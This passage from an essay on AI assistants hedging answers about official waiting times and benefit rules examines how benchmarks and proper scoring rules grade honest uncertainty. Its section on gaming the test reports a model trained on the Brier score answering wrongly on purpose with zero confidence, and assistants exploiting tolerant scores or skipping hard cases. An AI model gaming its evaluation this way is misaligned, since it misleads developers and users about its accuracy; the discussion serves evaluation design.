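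Tao, Yeh and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to attach numbers to hedges. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), they collected 50,000 ratings of how much confidence 10,000 sentences expressed, on a scale from 0 to 100. They kept only 12,762 of the ratings. Some raters had given 100 to sentences that declined to answer, which the instructions told them to score as 0. But the researchers also discarded ratings just for being some way from the average, so the low number doesn't mean three-quarters of the raters were careless.

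An assistant can avoid much of this by giving numbers for whatever the user needs to plan around. An applicant who reads "there may be delays" has to guess how long they will be, so "a three-month pause would make it twelve months" is more useful to her. Readers may take numbers as more exact than they are, so "about nine months" is safer than "9.0 months", even though the division gives exactly nine.

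### Whether hedges prevent misplaced reliance

Hedges can reduce reliance on wrong answers, but the effect depends on their wording. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong. An impersonal version, "there is uncertainty, but...", worked less well.

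In one experiment, 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI model that was wrong on four of them. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole reply, for each step of the reasoning, or for each word, with the doubtful words highlighted. None of these displays reliably made people's answers more accurate.

More detail didn't make people more careful either. People who saw highlighted words agreed with the model more often than those who saw no scores. People who saw a score for each step did fewer web searches and opened fewer links, perhaps because they felt that someone had already checked the steps. A score for the whole reply lowered people's confidence in their own answers but didn't make them agree with the model more.

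These were numerical scores and highlights, not sentences, and the scores may have been poor. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't select the scores for quality because they wanted to reflect current methods, which often remain overconfident when the answer is wrong. A hedge can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones if it appears almost equally often on both. Sadi and colleagues found something close to this in open-weight models.

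Developers can improve this somewhat by telling models to hedge when they are unsure. Tao and colleagues measured the average gap between the confidence a model's wording conveyed and how often the model was right. For GPT-5 mini on one set of factual questions, the instruction narrowed the gap from 48 points to 34, which is still large.

Research by Kim and colleagues, summarised by Zheng and colleagues, found that explanations could make people rely on an answer more, while sources could help them reject wrong ones. Both could make people less willing to ask a follow-up question. That makes the explanation in the third reply a risk, because its calculation would sound just as convincing if the assistant had used the wrong office's backlog. The reply should therefore give the two numbers and link to the page for each, so that someone who knows her office can spot the error.

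Many people won't follow the links. In a pilot study with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues included one reply that contradicted its own source, and only one person noticed. So the assistant needs to check the figures before it replies.

### Whether corrections erode trust in public bodies

An assistant with hundreds of millions of users could do real damage by teaching them to distrust official figures. Someone who stops believing the posted waiting time may also stop believing the office about filing deadlines, even though the office sets those itself. The caseworkers who ignored correct suggestions show that too little trust can do harm.

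But the third reply explains which cases the official figure of 5.6 months describes and why a new applicant will wait longer, without calling the figure wrong. USCIS gives a similar caution about its posted times, so the assistant isn't contradicting the agency. And an applicant who takes 5.6 months as a promise will spend more than three months believing the office has broken it, which will probably lower her opinion of the office.

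*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Yona and colleagues that users can trust a system with imperfect knowledge if it is honest about its uncertainty. The argument is about AI models and may also hold for public bodies, but testing that would require an experiment in which people see an official figure with and without an explanation and later learn the outcome.

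The objection is much stronger against an assistant that corrects official figures out of habit. When the posted time is already too long, as it was in Reno, adding months would undermine trust in the office and make the estimate worse. An assistant that gives a different figure from the official one should include its specific reason in the reply.

### Whether people just want one number

Many users dislike caveats. When OpenAI updated one of its ChatGPT models in March 2026, it said it had cut unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. A person who asks how long something takes may want to hear only "nine months."

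The third reply gives her that number in its first sentence. If she asks for a single figure, the assistant can shorten the reply to "About nine months, but I wouldn't sign anything that depends on it," which is still much better than answering 5.6.

One number isn't enough, because the best one depends on what she will use it for. Suppose she plans to rent a flat near her new job, which she can start only once she has her decision. Each month the flat is empty before then costs her $1,500, and each month she has the job but no flat costs her $500 in extra travel. To minimize her expected costs, she should rent from the date by which she has a 75% chance of a decision, because 1,500 ÷ (1,500 + 500) = 0.75. For someone with a cheap flat and an expensive commute, the two costs might be reversed, and he should choose the date by which he has a 25% chance.

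Given a forecast of eight to twelve months, one person might rent from month 11 and another from month 9. An assistant that doesn't know their costs can't choose the date for them, but they can choose it themselves if they have the range.

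## How to grade an honest hedge

The applicant at the invented office got three replies: the posted 5.6 months, no estimate, and about nine months with a range and reasons. The third would help her most, but an automatic test could easily give the first a higher mark. Such tests grade a reply against an answer key, which is a reference answer or a list of criteria. If the tester copied the key from the office's website, the correct answer is listed as 5.6 months and the nine-month reply is marked wrong.

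Test scores also influence how assistants behave, because developers in effect optimise for them when choosing training data and methods (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). If the common tests penalise honest hedges, developers will tend to build assistants that don't hedge.

### A key made from government text

The CitizenQuery test, which the Open Data Institute and its collaborators released in February 2026, has 22,066 questions about British public services. To make them, Majithia and colleagues collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and had a language model write questions in the style of Reddit posts. The model also answered each question from the page alone, and those answers serve as the test's answer key.

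A second, much smaller model (Llama 3.1 8B) then grades the reply by splitting it into separate claims and checking whether the key supports each one. *OpenGovCorpus*, an earlier version of the test by Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, had shown that simply comparing wording isn't enough, because it failed to catch answers that didn't suit the asker's circumstances.

The 11 models tested averaged between 0.75 and 0.87 out of 1 without seeing example answers first. Every model's median was higher than its average, which means most replies matched the key closely and a minority failed badly. Some failures would have hurt people. According to the Open Data Institute, one model answered that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate, and another told a pregnant woman that she could get a maternity grant in Scotland that isn't available there. GOV.UK settles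 both questions, so a key made from its text is the right tool for catching such errors.

The models almost never abstained. Their rates ranged from zero to 1.4%, but the software that detects abstentions mistakes about 0.7% of valid answers for abstentions, so only the highest rate, Kimi K2's, is clearly above the error rate. The instructions for writing the questions also called for "definite information only" and ruled out words such as "might" and "possibly". The test therefore shows that models rarely admit ignorance when GOV.UK has a definite answer, but not what they do when nobody has one.

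Its treatment of uncertainty is also uneven. An answer with a disclaimer still counts as an answer, but a reply that only points out a mistaken assumption in the question, or sets out two opposing views, counts as an abstention. Abstentions get no score and are left out of the average. The Open Data Institute's motto that giving no advice is better than giving bad advice therefore has no direct effect on a model's score. A model could raise its average by declining the questions it would get wrong, although this would show in its abstention rate.

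### What the formula does to a true addition

The score, called F1@K, combines two fractions:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the reply

recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the key (at most 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the answer key has four facts. A reply that gives only those four has a precision and recall of 1, and scores 1. Another reply gives the same four facts and adds four true claims about practice, for example that the office misses its deadline in 40% of cases. The key doesn't support the additions, so precision falls to 0.5 and the score to 0.67.

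The problem is more with the answer key than with the formula. If the key also included the four facts about practice, the fuller reply would score 1, and the reply that kept to the official text would score 0.67 because it would cover only half of the key.

Majithia and colleagues chose this score partly to penalise repetition, but it doesn't if the judge counts each repeat as a supported claim. If the fuller reply stated each official fact four times, 16 of its 20 claims would be supported, and its score would rise from 0.67 to 0.89.

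The reported results don't fit a strict reading of the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 made on average 16.6 more claims than the key had facts, yet it had the highest average score, 0.87. If all the extra claims had been unsupported, a typical key would need about 57 facts to produce that score, but the keys average only 499 characters, or roughly 80 words. If a key had ten facts, which is more plausible, the judge must have accepted about 21 of the reply's 27 claims.

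Some of those claims were probably repeats. Majithia and colleagues describe the longest replies as containing "repeated or loosely related information", although their check of the claim-splitting step rarely found overlaps. The judge may also have accepted claims because they sounded right, whether or not the key contained them. This is a guess, since human reviewers who checked a sample saw only minor differences from the judge's verdicts.

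A second run also suggests that the judge accepted many of the extra claims. When Llama 3.1 8B was given three example answers first, its extra claims fell from 8.4 to 5.0 per reply. Its score also fell, from 0.84 to 0.80, although cutting unsupported claims should have raised it. The same model was the judge, so it may have favoured its own replies in both runs.

A lenient judge would not penalize an honest reply for adding facts about what happens in practice. But it might also accept a false addition, and a tester couldn't tell from the score whether an addition was true.

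The choice of answer key also affects comparisons between assistants. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* reports that the government's chatbot scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions. That may well be true, but a standard based on published GOV.UK content favours a chatbot that uses only that content.

### An assistant that couldn't confirm the rule

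Public Benefits Bench, the SNAP test from Vals AI, accounts for what happens in practice, but an honest hedge can still lose points, as one published conversation seems to show.

The client asks how long her remaining SNAP benefits will stay on her card now that she is no longer eligible in Missouri. The assistant finds that federal rules give states two options. Under one, benefits expire after 274 days without account activity, so even a $1 purchase restarts the 274 days. Under the other, each month's deposit expires 274 days after the state issued it, however often she uses the card.

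The assistant couldn't find out which option Missouri had chosen, because the information wasn't on the state's public pages and its policy memos were password-protected. The assistant told the client this and advised her to plan for the stricter option. When she gave the dates of two deposits, it calculated that they could expire on 8 February and 8 March 2027, and suggested spending everything by late January. It also gave her the exact question to ask the state.

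According to Vals AI's notes for the question, Missouri uses the stricter option. The assistant's advice was therefore right, and a client who followed it would lose nothing. The reply met three of five criteria, or 60%.

Vals AI published the mark but not which two criteria the reply failed. One of the five points in the notes is Missouri's rule, so the reply may have failed a criterion for not stating it. The reply also barely mentioned another point, a warning against building up a large balance because of the risk of theft. If that was one of the two failures, the mark partly reflects a real omission.

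If one criterion did require Missouri's rule, pass-or-fail grading would treat very different replies alike. An assistant that confidently named the wrong option would fail, just as the honest one did, but the wrong answer might lead a client to make a small purchase every few months, believing this protected her balance, and lose the money. An assistant that guessed correctly would pass.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, adds to the uncertainty because it agrees with human experts on only about four criteria in five. The three other models that Vals AI considered for the job did slightly worse. If the judge's errors are independent, all five of its verdicts on a reply will match an expert's only about a third of the time. The Missouri reply's 3 out of 5 could easily have been a 2 or a 4. A single mark is weak evidence because it varies much more than an average over hundreds of questions.

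Letting the judge abstain may not help, because a tester who discarded the answers it abstained on could be discarding mostly correct ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that when a judge's verdict was an unstable "cannot judge", 79% to 89% of the answers were correct.

### Why ordinary grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues explain that when a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing can only help. An assistant that thought Missouri's two options equally likely would expect half a point from guessing and none from saying "I don't know."

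On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it abstained more often.

The old remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the assistant should know the penalty in advance, which they call an open rubric. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing between Missouri's options has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, and abstaining scores 0. If a wrong answer loses L points, answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L ÷ (1 + L), which is 75% here.

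This would stop an assistant from guessing Missouri's rule. But it would give the same mark to a bare "I don't know" as to the reply that advised the client to spend the money by January. It also requires answers that are simply right or wrong, and a forecast such as "about nine months, perhaps eight to twelve" isn't that kind of answer.

### Scoring a stated probability

Weather forecasters have faced this problem for decades, and they solve it with proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes.

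One way to grade a hedge about a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an assistant believes that an applicant has a 74% chance of a decision within eight months. If it states 74%, its expected score is about 0.19. Exaggerating to 100% raises the expected score to 0.26, and retreating to a safe-sounding 50% raises it to 0.25.

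Without the squaring, an assistant would score better by exaggerating its confidence. The expected gap is 0.38 if the assistant states 74%, but only 0.26 if it states 100%. A tester who graded by the plain gap would train assistants to sound certain.

Statisticians use "hedging" differently here, to mean stating something other than one's true belief to protect one's score. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, notes that proper rules "discourage hedging" in this sense. Proper rules reward a hedge that honestly reports uncertainty.

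### Scoring a range

An applicant usually needs a range of months, and for that there is the interval score. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain it for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, but it works equally well for waiting times. In their version, lower is better:

score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the range

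Here α is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so the forecaster loses ten points for each month by which the outcome misses the range, plus one point for each month of the range's width.

The table applies this to the invented office. The woman who files at month 10 waits 9 months if nothing changes, 12 if there is a three-month pause, and 15 if the office starts putting urgent cases first.

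| Forecast (as an 80% range) | Wait of 9 months | Wait of 12 months | Wait of 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 months exactly | 34 | 64 | 94 |
| 7 to 11 months | 4 | 14 | 44 |
| 8 to 12 months | 4 | 4 | 34 |
| 1 to 36 months | 35 | 35 | 35 |

If she waits nine months, the bare official figure scores 34 because it misses by 3.4 months. The range of 1 to 36 months can hardly be wrong, but it scores 35 because it is 35 months wide. False precision and empty caution score about equally badly, and both do far worse than an honest range.

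The penalty of ten points a month makes the rule proper. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to extend the top of its range from 11 months to 12. The extra month always loses one point, but it saves ten if the wait turns out to be 12 months or more, so extending is worthwhile when the chance of such a wait is above 10%. The same reasoning applies to the bottom of the range, so the assistant does best when it leaves a 10% chance on each side, which is an honest 80% range.

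A tester who checked only how often ranges contained the outcome could miss a serious fault. In a simulation, Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of making 95% ranges, and all three contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges on average scored worse than the standard one because its ranges shrank to a single point when the outcome was hardest to predict. An assistant that gave precise waiting times during a policy upheaval would have the same fault.

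The office presents 5.6 months as an 80th percentile, so treating it as a range of zero width may seem unfair. An alternative is to score a single date by how much money someone would lose by relying on it. The renter from the previous section loses $1,500 for each month she rents her flat too early and $500 for each month she rents it too late. If her decision comes at month nine, she loses $5,100 by trusting the posted time and renting from month 5.6, but $1,000 by renting from month 11. The official figure therefore still does badly. Bracher and colleagues likewise suggest that the choice of score should depend on the consequences of different errors.

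### Forecasts from a past date

A fuller test would include questions whose answers the assistant could not have looked up. The tester picks a past date, gives the assistant only the pages that existed then, and asks how long someone who filed that day would wait. She then compares the forecast with the actual wait.

The date has to be later than the end of the model's training text. Otherwise, the text may include news of a pause that an applicant couldn't have foreseen. If the training text ended a year ago, the tester has at most a year of outcomes, and many cases will still be open.

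She can't leave out the open cases, for the same reason that a percentile of finished cases misleads. Suppose ten people filed on the chosen date. Six got decisions after eight to ten months, and four are still waiting after 14 months. One assistant forecast 7 to 11 months, and another forecast 7 to 20. On each of the six finished cases, the first scores 4 and the second 13, so the first looks much better. But the first has already missed the other four by at least three months, so it will score at least 34 on each. Over all ten cases, the second assistant will have the better score, whenever the last four decisions come.

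The tester needs cases from many offices and dates. A single pause delays everyone in the queue, so a thousand applicants at the same office are closer to one test than to a thousand. The cases also need to include some where the official figure was too high, as it was in Reno. Otherwise an assistant could score well by adding a few months to every official figure.

Bracher and colleagues also recommend separating the score into the width of the ranges, the penalty for outcomes above them and the penalty for outcomes below them. An assistant that relies too heavily on posted times would show a large penalty for waits above its ranges at offices with growing queues. The tester should also score the official figure on the same cases to see whether the assistant improved on it.

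The hardest part is getting the outcomes. USCIS records when it received and decided each case, but an outside tester would need the agency to share those records. She could follow volunteers instead, although they may not be typical applicants.

### Pairs of stable and volatile questions

An assistant can get a reputation for honesty by hedging everything. To detect this, a tester can ask two questions about the same office, such as which form to file and how long the decision will take. The official text settles the first question, so an assistant should lose marks for hedging there, but it should hedge its answer to the second. An assistant that hedges both answers or neither hasn't distinguished between the two questions.

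Pairs can also span a rule change. A refugee waiting for a green card who asked about Medicaid on 30 September 2026 should have got a different answer from one who asked on 1 October. An assistant that gives both the same answer, however carefully hedged, has missed the change.

Sadi and colleagues used a similar design, asking each question with and without its key detail. Because the two versions share an answer, a difference in the results can't come from one question being harder than the other. The best reply to the incomplete version is often to ask for the missing detail, so they counted such requests separately from right and wrong answers.

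Graders can agree with each other and still apply the wrong rule. The two people who graded the replies agreed on 92.5% of a shared sample, but both had marked replies like "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as incorrect, although the written rules said to count them as abstentions. An audit before the analysis corrected 247 labels. Of the 239 requests for clarification and refusals in the final count for incomplete questions, 238 had first been labeled incorrectly. If those labels had stayed as errors, the error rate on those questions would have been about 68% instead of 52%.

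CitizenQuery has no separate category for responses that ask the user for details. The Open Data Institute criticised one model for giving a small charity a tax deadline without asking what legal form the charity took. If the model had only asked that question, the test would probably have recorded an abstention.

### Whether hedges track errors

A hedge is useful only if hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) includes a simple check that any tester could copy. It takes the claims that two models made from their own knowledge, groups them by their wording, and reports the accuracy of each group.

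| Wording | Qwen: share of answers | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: share of answers | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 24% | 80% | 42% | 71% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 5% | 42% | 20% | 51% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 4% | 28% | 10% | 30% |
| No such wording | 68% | 59% | 29% | 61% |

For both models, accuracy falls as the wording gets weaker, as it should. But about two-thirds of Qwen's answers gave no signal of confidence, and four in ten of those were wrong. A tester should therefore report how often an assistant signals its confidence as well as how accurate the signals are. The hedges Sadi and colleagues studied were a much weaker signal.

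Counting hedges would be a poor substitute for this check. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that having models hedge brought only limited and inconsistent improvement. For Mistral 7B, the average gap between expressed confidence and accuracy rose slightly, from 0.239 to 0.251.

Hedging correct answers also does harm. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI system hedged when its own estimates were uncertain, and 13 of the 42 messages it flagged were correct. Acceptance of those correct messages fell from 87% to 49%. The sample is small, but a fall of that size suggests that a test should penalize hedging a right answer as well as failing to hedge a wrong one.

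### A separate mark for usable advice

The best feature of the Missouri reply was a plan that worked under either rule. None of these scores would have reflected that feature, so it needs a separate score.

One way to grade an honest hedge is with a checklist. The grader could check for a number or a range, the condition that would change it, where to look for that change, and an action that makes sense either way. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* uses a related form with fixed fields that the judge fills in order, starting with whether the reply commits to an answer at all and only later considering whether the answer is right. A serious error cuts the score to a quarter. Separate fields let a tester see whether a reply lost marks for caution or for a mistake.

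A more direct method is to ask the client what she now plans to do. At the end of the Missouri conversation, the simulated client sums up what she has learned and says she will spend the whole balance by late January 2027. A grader who knows Missouri's rule can see at once that the plan is safe. The same method would reveal the problem with the reply "5.6 months", because the applicant would say she was giving notice on her flat for month six.

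A simulated client may understand a long reply better than a tired person reading it on a phone. The Missouri assistant's answers filled several screens with tables, warnings and phone numbers. Testers would need to try at least a sample of replies on real people.

The mark should also reflect the stakes. Vals AI notes that leaving a question about office hours unanswered matters much less than misleading someone about her eligibility, and it hopes to sort its questions by stakes. A Missouri client could lose months of benefits because an answer left out a caveat about a $1 purchase, while a missing phone number would delay her by only a minute.

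### How an assistant could game the test

Many natural ways of grading can be gamed. Suppose a tester counts a forecast as right if it is within two months of the actual wait. An assistant that expects a wait of six months without a pause and ten months with one can answer "eight months" and be marked right either way, even though it is sure that the wait won't be eight months. The FluSight challenge, a forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, used a score with this kind of tolerance until its 2018/19 edition. Bracher and colleagues note that the score was improper.

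A proper scoring rule isn't safe on its own if the assistant can influence what it is graded on. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions and state their confidence (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*). When the Brier score was the only reward, the accuracy of one model, Qwen 2.5 3B, fell almost to zero. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score every time, and it is much easier to produce than a right one.

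Adding a point for each correct answer fixed this, but only if the Brier score didn't count for too much. When the same model was trained for correctness only, it got 21% of the hardest questions in one set right. When it was trained with the Brier score counted double, it got under 10% right. Its accuracy on the easiest questions fell less, from 63% to 53%. With the Brier score counted double, a model that is less than 50% sure of an answer can score better by getting it wrong on purpose.

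An assistant can't make its forecast more accurate by changing how long a green card takes, but it could swap the question for an easier one, such as whether the applicant will have a decision within 20 years. The tester should fix in advance what the assistant has to forecast, and keep the mark for usable advice alongside the calibration score.

An assistant could also raise its score by declining the hard cases. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they cover exactly the same situations. If one assistant forecasts for every office and another skips the ones in turmoil, the second will look better without forecasting better. The tester can prevent this by filling each gap with a standard forecast, such as the official figure, and scoring that.

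### Cost, and keys that expire

Running the assistants is affordable. Testing Claude Opus 5 on all 230 private questions would cost about $900, at Vals AI's reported $3.95 per question. The experts who write and check the criteria would probably cost more, as would the case records for the forecasts. Majithia and colleagues cut costs by having a language model write their key and a small one do the grading, but three people checked only 100 of the 22,066 entries by hand.

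An answer key made from current rules also goes out of date. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would be outdated "almost immediately after release", and the Open Data Institute plans to refresh it regularly. If each rule changes on average every 18 months, only about 72% of the key's entries will still be right after six months. An assistant that kept up with every change would then score about 72% on the old key, while one that had learned the old rules would score 100%.

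SNAP expiry rules show how quickly this can happen. In November 2025 the federal government urged all states to adopt the stricter option that Missouri uses. The assistant in the published conversation found that Louisiana would switch on 14 June 2026, five days after Vals AI published its benchmark. Any entry that described Louisiana's old rule would then have been wrong.

Each entry should therefore list its source, the date someone last checked it, and the date of any change that is already law. Before each run, the tester can recheck the entries likely to change and leave out any she can't confirm. She should also grade each reply by the rule that applied on the day the assistant gave it, since an answer that was correct in May could look wrong in July.

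Once the outcome of a forecast is known, later policy changes can't alter it. If someone filed on 1 March 2025 and got her decision on 1 December, she waited nine months. The drawback is that the tester has to wait nine months to grade the forecast.
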